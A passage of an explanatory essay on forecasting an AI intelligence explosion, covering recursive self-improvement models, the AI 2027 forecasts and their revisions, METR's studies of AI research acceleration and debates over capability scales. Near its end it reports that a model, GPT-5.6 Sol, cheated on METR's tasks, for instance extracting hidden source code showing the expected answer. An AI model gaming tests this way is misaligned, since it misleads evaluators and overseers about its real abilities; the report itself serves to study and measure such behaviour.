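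Tadepalli applies this idea to AI research and replaces r with two conditions, each with its own version of r that must be above 1. AI must produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks it can do (efficiency), and it must keep taking over tasks from people (capability). If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks.

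Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while laboratory staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold. The capability ratio is harder to estimate because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. If difficulty depends only on length, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing past growth that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a capability ratio of 3.45.

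Tadepalli then drew random values for the inputs 200,000 times, from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends partly on the chosen ranges, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

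### Training runs that take months

Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In their example, software quality doubles every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast, so it would have to double about six times during one such training run. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time these methods could save.

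Even if a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, r still affects how fast A grows. Li and colleagues find that when every improvement takes a fixed time to have an effect, the number of digits in A eventually multiplies by r in each such period. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of digits would almost quadruple every year, so A would still grow faster than any exponential.

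### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

A forecaster can look for acceleration before full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the current loop, which still includes people, could sustain an acceleration without more staff or computing power. In a note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the researchers explain that they want to know whether AI capabilities will start growing faster.

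Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much research effort improves software (r), how much software gains improve AI's capabilities, and how much more capable AI adds to research effort. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so r is about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

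They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped software engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. To meet the 15% threshold, it would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

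Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and speeding up a person's tasks usually increases total research by less than the speedup, because research also needs compute. Both points strengthen their conclusion. But they also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If only that number in their formula is changed, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the loop is already strong enough. Their result therefore depends on the same poorly measured number that contributes most to Tadepalli's uncertainty.

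The companies have better figures. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, found no data on how much laboratories spend running AI for their own research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report such information.

Cunningham and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" differently from Chan and colleagues, reserving it for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. They call the weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration". If ten years' worth of AI progress happened in 2029 and growth then levelled off, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'.

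### What "software quality" measures

The derivation of r is straightforward when A is the efficiency of running AI, because halving the computing that each AI researcher needs doubles the number of researchers. But Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model with the same chips, but can't run twice as many copies of it.

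To use these estimates, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If the effective workforce is instead proportional to A^c, where A is training efficiency, progress accelerates only when c × λ exceeds β. Nobody has measured c, but with their central values it has to be above 0.72, which means that doubling training efficiency has to be equivalent to having at least 65% more researchers. If the effect is smaller, progress slows down even though the published value of r is 1.39.

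The choice of measure makes a large difference even if only running costs count. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, but it can't explain the 100-fold difference between the estimates.

A deeper problem with the standard model is that more researchers may not make up for a lack of better ones. Tadepalli notes that in this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would change the world much. Ord therefore says the standard model describes an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and that a model of an actual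 intelligence explosion is still missing. He regards the standard model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

A better measure could raise or lower r. If a small gain in intelligence has the same effect as adding a huge number of researchers, r is higher than estimated. But if A measures intelligence itself, A may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower.

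Even a rapid rise in the right kind of software quality might not have the effects people expect. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at optimising code, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at running a company. AI might also run out of things to optimise. If a piece of code already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, further research can at most double its speed.

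### Whether past estimates apply to AI researchers

Every published estimate of r comes from a period when people did most of the research and computing power was growing quickly. Some software improvements work much better in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier. Part of the apparent software progress may therefore have depended on extra chips, in which case r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

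Other biases go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, and including them could raise r. AI systems doing research might also learn more from each experiment than people do. But millions of copies of one model might all have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

The equation may fail at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could increase research labour by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill think this is implausible because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

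They recommend experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. These methods could narrow the range for r before full automation, although the results would still mostly describe human researchers.

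After full automation, anyone with the right data could check whether software progress was accelerating. But r above 1 is a claim about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, and the world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A sceptic could therefore attribute any acceleration to the new chips. A forecast could avoid this dispute by specifying how to subtract their effect. One example is a forecast that within two years of full automation, the computing needed to train a model to a named standard will be halving every month.

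## Definitions by what AI systems can do

Nobody can observe r directly, but a company could probably tell whether AI was doing all its programming. Some forecasters therefore describe the approach to a singularity as a series of milestones, each defined by work that AI can do.

### Two early versions

Bostrom timed take-off from the point when AI reaches roughly human level. He called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. These categories are so broad that people who agreed on when take-off began would rarely disagree about which one applied. But AI doesn't reach human level at everything at once, so the starting date is hard to determine.

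In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined take-off by the share of cognitive tasks AI could do, rather than by a single human level. Take-off begins when AI could readily do 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to use AI for the task and could reorganise their work to do so within a year.

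Davidson's model is compute-centred because it converts both milestones into effective compute, which is the computing used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If doing all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, take-off lasts four years. It will be shorter if AI speeds up research along the way, which the model includes for both software and chips. Davidson's median estimate for take-off was about three years.

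With his settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because the milestone stayed the same, this is a real revision of the forecast. Anyone scoring the forecast would still need a list of cognitive tasks, with a value for each, and a way to judge what AI could do in workplaces that hadn't adopted it.

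### AI 2027 and its curve

The AI Futures Project is a research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as an AI system that can do any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, then a superintelligent AI researcher, and finally a system far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

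To forecast the take-off, the group estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. It guessed that research would go 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher and 250 times as fast with a superintelligent one. At 25 times the old pace, a step that would take people twenty years takes about ten months. Forecasters who agree about how hard the remaining problems are could therefore expect very different take-offs if they disagree about the speedups.

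AI 2027's date for the superhuman coder depended largely on the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete. Titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) criticized this part of the forecast. The forecast gave a lot of weight to a superexponential curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity by then, whatever the time horizon was at the start.

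This makes the forecast strangely insensitive to how good AI is now. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. If today's time horizon is 15 minutes, the curve reaches that in 28 months. If today's time horizon is one second, which is 900 times shorter, the curve takes 39 months, less than a year longer. On an ordinary exponential curve with the same first doubling, the difference would be almost four years. The forecast does, however, depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it took 9 months, the curve would reach infinity in 90 months instead of 45.

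The project's main defence of this shape is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon will be infinite. That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right amount.

The group had also publicised a graph with a simpler curve than the one its model used. In a thread called *tdko's shortform*, one of the model's authors apologised for this and thought it reasonable for people to judge the group by the graph. The author also acknowledged a bug in how the model handled the speedup from AI. But the author argued that, with or without the bug, GPT-5's performance did not strongly contradict the original model's path to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

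### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new one starts from trends in computing power, research staff and time horizons, and runs many simulations with different settings. The group warns that only some of these settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

Each simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets a company carry out experiments faster. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The simulation records when AI reaches these milestones:

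| Milestone | Definition in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Does all of a company's coding work, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does all AI research, making human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
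| Artificial superintelligence | Is ahead of the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The two definitions that double a gap need a way to measure it. Suppose the best researcher gets four times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. A superintelligent researcher would then get 16 times as much as the best human if gaps are measured as ratios, but only 2.5 times as much if they are measured as differences.

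Once AI does all the research, simulated take-offs range from those that take a few months to those that fizzle out until more computing power arrives. The outcome depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find, a test much like whether r exceeds 1. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped to build the model, put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30% in under a year and 60% in under three years. With his settings, the model gave 26% and 43%. He raised the second figure so much partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing.

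### Why the dates moved

The group has published four updates since *AI 2027*, and journalists often report them as a single date moving back and forth. The table shows the median dates given by its two most prominent forecasters and the milestone each date refers to.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
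| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Even in April 2025, the year in the scenario's title was not the forecasters' median. One contributor's post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". After the December revision, Kokotajlo said in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that his group's timelines were longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and had since become a bit longer.

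Most of the December change came from a better way to model how AI speeds up research before full automation, rather than from new evidence or a new milestone. The AI Futures Project reports that this was the main reason its model's median for full coding automation moved back by three to five years. Lifland's own median moved less because he had distrusted the old model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own estimate was already 2030. The milestone also changed, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder. Lifland considers an automated coder slightly less demanding, so this should have brought the date forward.

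By April 2026, time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If ten doublings remain, Kokotajlo's change brings the milestone 15 months closer.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months a doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months on an exponential curve. He hadn't changed the definition of an automated coder, only his guess about which test result would indicate one. Still, someone could make a forecast come true sooner in this way without AI improving at all. Here it can't be the whole explanation, since the update lists no such change for Lifland and his median moved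 at least as far. (The April update gives his earlier median as early 2032, not mid-2032, so he moved by either a year and a half or two years.)

Outside forecasters can confuse these definitions. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had worked with the *AI 2027* team, published a chart showing Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moving towards FutureSearch's more conservative view during 2025 and then sharply back. The chart labels every date as a forecast of superhuman coders, but its source for April 2026 gives dates for automated coders. Part of the reversal may therefore come from comparing two different milestones.

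### Three ways to reach August 2026

The August update changed the method more than the dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way to forecast the automated coder. They said it was unclear which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be, and that people disagreed sharply about how superexponential the trend should be. These objections are close to titotal's. The update kept time horizons as one of three methods and added two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

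The three forecasters preferred uplift, and a simple forecast based on it uses three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. His estimates therefore imply an automated coder in about May 2028.

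Estimates of current uplift vary a lot. A METR study, which Kokotajlo treated as a rough lower bound, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The threshold matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, adds only about four months.

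Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him basically the same answer. But he chose the settings for all three, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three people working separately.

The group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Removing possible slowdowns makes a forecast earlier without any new information about AI. It also means that if governments impose a long pause, a missed date won't show that the forecaster was wrong. The model now also includes the time needed to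 train a new system with improved software, which makes the fastest take-offs less likely and is consistent with Ord's argument about generation times.

### The November update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. Every forecaster in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher that year, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

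This time the main cause was evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week study of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the central result, that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

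They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in capability on software research | July or December 2027 |
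| Use a simple model by Davidson | During 2027, if better software alone can sustain an explosion |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on information from or about Anthropic, so a mistake in that information could shift several dates together. The last method keeps only the simulations that fit what happened, which assumes that the model is sound and one of its rarer paths has come true. But when something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model, but couldn't reach strong conclusions. When they also required simulations to show a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date became later because fewer of the simulations were growing at an extreme rate.

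Other readers of the same evidence changed their views less. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was a little below 50%. The novelist Ramez Naam, who had argued with Dvorsky about the word "singularity", preferred records of real work. He reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete inside the company lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. METR studied a different company and measured mainly test scores, so both findings could be correct.

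Before November, the group itself also estimated that progress was slower than in the scenario, at 65% of its pace in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The estimate was later raised to about 75%. By November, the group thought the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Kokotajlo's headline date moved from mid-2028 in April to 2027 in November, but his view changed more than that, because the April date was for an AI that does the coding and the November date was for one that does all the research. The August and November forecasts are easier to compare because both include figures for the superhuman AI researcher. Between those two forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved at least a year earlier, and Lifland's moved about three years earlier.

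### A choice that no company faces

The AI Futures Project has described the automated coder in two ways. In December 2025, the group described it as an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In its April 2026 update, the group described it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

These two points can be far apart. Suppose that a company's engineers could finish 100 projects a year without AI, that its AI could finish 300 without engineers, and that together they finish 1,000. If the company had to choose, it would keep the AI, so it has an automated coder in the second sense. It doesn't have one in the first sense, because it would finish 700 fewer projects a year if it laid off the engineers. Years could pass between the two points if people remained good at a few things that the AI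 did badly.

The preference definition does avoid a problem with a strict replacement definition, under which one obscure task that only a person could do would delay the milestone indefinitely, even if AI had transformed everything else.

However, companies can use both engineers and AI, so none of them has to choose between the two. Staffing decisions wouldn't show whether AI could replace engineers either, because a company might lay engineers off to save money long before AI could replace them, or keep them to check the AI's work for safety.

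Managers would need more than a week to observe each half of the choice separately. If an AI service failed for a week, they wouldn't see how much the engineers could do alone, because engineers who had relied on AI for years would need longer to relearn old habits. If the engineers all went on holiday for a week, managers wouldn't see how much the AI could do alone, because software that nobody understood might run well for months before it failed.

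Longer experiments become harder to run as a company gets closer to having an automated coder, because fewer engineers will agree to give up AI for a study. METR got its low estimates of uplift by comparing developers' work with and without AI, but thought they were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

Surveys are easier to run, but their results are harder to interpret. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's employees who used its most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled. The two figures are compatible, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments. If an uplift of 20 marks the automated coder, it matters a great deal whether the present figure is nearer to 12, as those employees believed,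 or 2, as Kokotajlo estimated in August.

The November headline uses another hypothetical choice. Lifland and colleagues say the superhuman AI researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, though no company employs such a team. In December, the group had said that this system would make all human researchers obsolete, which is a stricter condition for the same reason as with coding.

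A manager inside the company can best judge such preferences, but managers may disagree and have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. Outsiders depend on what the company lets them see. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. Even someone with full access may be uncertain. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much.

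### Developers as judges

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had succeeded. It described the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while people still set the research priorities.

This goal is clearer than "AGI" because it names a kind of task and a length. But "under human direction" could mean anything from a single instruction to constant correction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI could fairly reply that interns need supervision too, but a critic could just as fairly say that someone who has to intervene in most half-day tasks hasn't delegated several days of work. The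 definition doesn't specify how much intervention is allowed, and OpenAI chose the goal, measured performance against it and announced the result.

OpenAI may well be right about what its system can do. It could have let outsiders check by publishing a set of tasks in advance, with a limit on human help and a required success rate, and asking someone else to grade the results. Such rules will be even more necessary for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

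Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November assessment alongside the policy and thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes her conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and writes that it did not surprise him. Outsiders can at least apply a written threshold to published evidence, whereas only the company's managers know whether it would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

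Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast an event instead of a preference. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. A company's records could show whether anyone had worked on the successor. But "no human involvement" depends on the company's choices as well as on the AI. A cautious company could prevent the event by keeping people in charge of a system that no longer needed them, while a reckless one could bring it about by leaving a mediocre system to build a worse successor.

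## Which scale of AI capability a forecast should use

Anyone who forecasts a milestone by extending a trend needs a number for how capable AI is now. Most forecasters use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Sceptics object that there is no agreed measure of intelligence, so a trend in these numbers may mean very little. Ord splits this objection into two problems. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is, so they may rank AI systems differently. The second, which he thinks is much less widely recognised, is that even people who agreed on the ranking could disagree about how far apart the systems are. This second problem matters to forecasters because the spacing determines whether progress seems to be speeding up.

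### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, nearly all in software. One of the easiest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from four file names. One of the harder ones, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For tasks without usable timings, an expert estimated the length.

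Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which systems succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, a system with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. So a system with a ten-hour time horizon can't necessarily work unsupervised for ten hours, or do everything a person can do in less time.

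From 2019 to early 2025, time horizons doubled about every 207 days. But the length of a time horizon depends on which people were timed. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If METR had timed people who were ten times faster at every task, every time horizon would be ten times shorter. The doubling time would stay the same, but AI would reach any particular time horizon 3.3 doublings later, which is about 13 months if time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026.

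### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The ECI covers a wider range of abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Most systems have been tested on only some of them, so Epoch AI compares the benchmarks using systems that have taken more than one. If the same systems score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is probably harder, and a new system gets more credit for doing well on it.

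Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A system whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. The tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different values of α, so as a system's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

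The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other system relative to those two. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, just as 15°C is not 50% hotter than 10°C. Epoch AI acknowledges that ECI values are abstract, and publishes a chart that converts them into expected scores on particular tests. A time horizon is easier to understand, but the ECI can keep rising after AI has mastered some of its tests, as long as someone adds harder ones.

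### The same progress in different shapes

Ord uses chess to show how much the scale matters. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning, ignoring draws. Suppose a chess program gains 40 points a year while its opponent's rating stays the same.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
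| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the program's progress is linear in Elo points, exponential in the odds of winning, and levels off in the chance of winning. This weakens Thorstad's objection that computers have improved only linearly at chess, because the same improvement is exponential when measured in odds.

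Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, applies this argument to AI in general. Progress rises gently on the ECI and steeply in hours of time horizon, but he thinks these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. He also doubts that hours are a natural unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, the step between them would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

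Lewis suspects that the exponential curve comes partly from how much longer the people METR timed took on harder tasks. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, then AI that improves by equal steps in difficulty will have an exponentially growing time horizon. He accepts that the numbers fit either description, so someone who thinks time is the right measure of ability can still say that AI is improving exponentially.

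Taking logarithms doesn't make the steps equal either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also estimated each system's ability directly from its results on the whole set of tasks. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

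The choice of scale can greatly change a predicted date. Suppose the best time horizon was one hour a year ago and is two hours now. Reaching 16 hours will take another 14 years if the horizon gains an hour every year, but only three if it doubles every year.

Forecasters can check which scale's trend line has fitted past data, though they can't settle the choice by asking what intelligence is. The logarithm of the time horizon has risen roughly linearly since 2019, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considered the trend clear enough to suggest that METR was measuring something real. This is a good reason to extend the line on a logarithmic scale for a few more doublings, but much weaker evidence about tasks a hundred times longer, because nobody knows how difficulty increases with length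 in that range.

Changes in the speed of progress are harder to establish than the trend itself. Both the ECI and the time horizon show progress accelerating in about 2024, but Lewis thinks both scales could have been distorted in the same way, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new "reasoning" models were built for. On these tests, a small gain in ability tends to produce a larger gain in score. METR's tasks combine a very short set with a longer set, and progress seemed to speed up at about the point where AI moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would produce the same pattern.

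### When infinity is harmless

Ord proves that switching from a quantity to its logarithm can't create or remove a finite-time singularity, because if the quantity passes every finite limit by some date, its logarithm does too. But the switch can change whether growth is superexponential. For example, the sequence 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000 grows superexponentially, while its base-10 logarithms, 1, 2, 4 and 8, grow exponentially.

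This result has limited practical use. The hyperbola in the first table of growth shapes started at 60 and became infinite after 50 years. Its base-10 logarithm is about 3.5 a year before the end and still only 11 one second before, so an observer who plotted the logarithm would have almost no warning.

The result doesn't apply to every pair of measures, because some aren't related in this way. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, and a similar measure for an AI system is the average number of tasks it does per mistake. Suppose that a system makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks, and that this rate falls by one percentage point a year. It does 10 tasks per mistake at first, 20 after five years and 100 after nine. After ten years it makes no mistakes, so the number is infinite. The number of tasks per mistake grows hyperbolically, even though the success rate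 rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

Ord compares this to a puzzle in physics. In the original equations for a black hole, a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, which they call a coordinate singularity, came from the coordinates they were using.

METR's time horizon resembles the mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. *AI 2027* could therefore be right that the time horizon will become infinite one day, even if nothing else about AI does. Ord also doubts that such growth in the time horizon would make generation times shrink rapidly, since it measures duration, not speed.

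Ord thinks that computing efficiency could similarly go to infinity while AI remained worse than people at work that no program can mark.

### Readings from 2026

METR had trouble keeping its test hard enough. At the start of 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In its February 2026 progress report, METR said that the best systems could already do almost all of the larger set. The fitted curve needs failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point, so METR doesn't consider the current set reliable for time horizons above about 16 hours.

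As systems approach this ceiling, small decisions about the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, or only about six weeks of progress if time horizons double every four months. Better results can also lower a system's time horizon. According to Lewis, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about a quarter shorter if the model had made no mistakes on short tasks, because the fitted curve would be steeper and would cross 50% at a shorter task length.

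A much larger uncertainty appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
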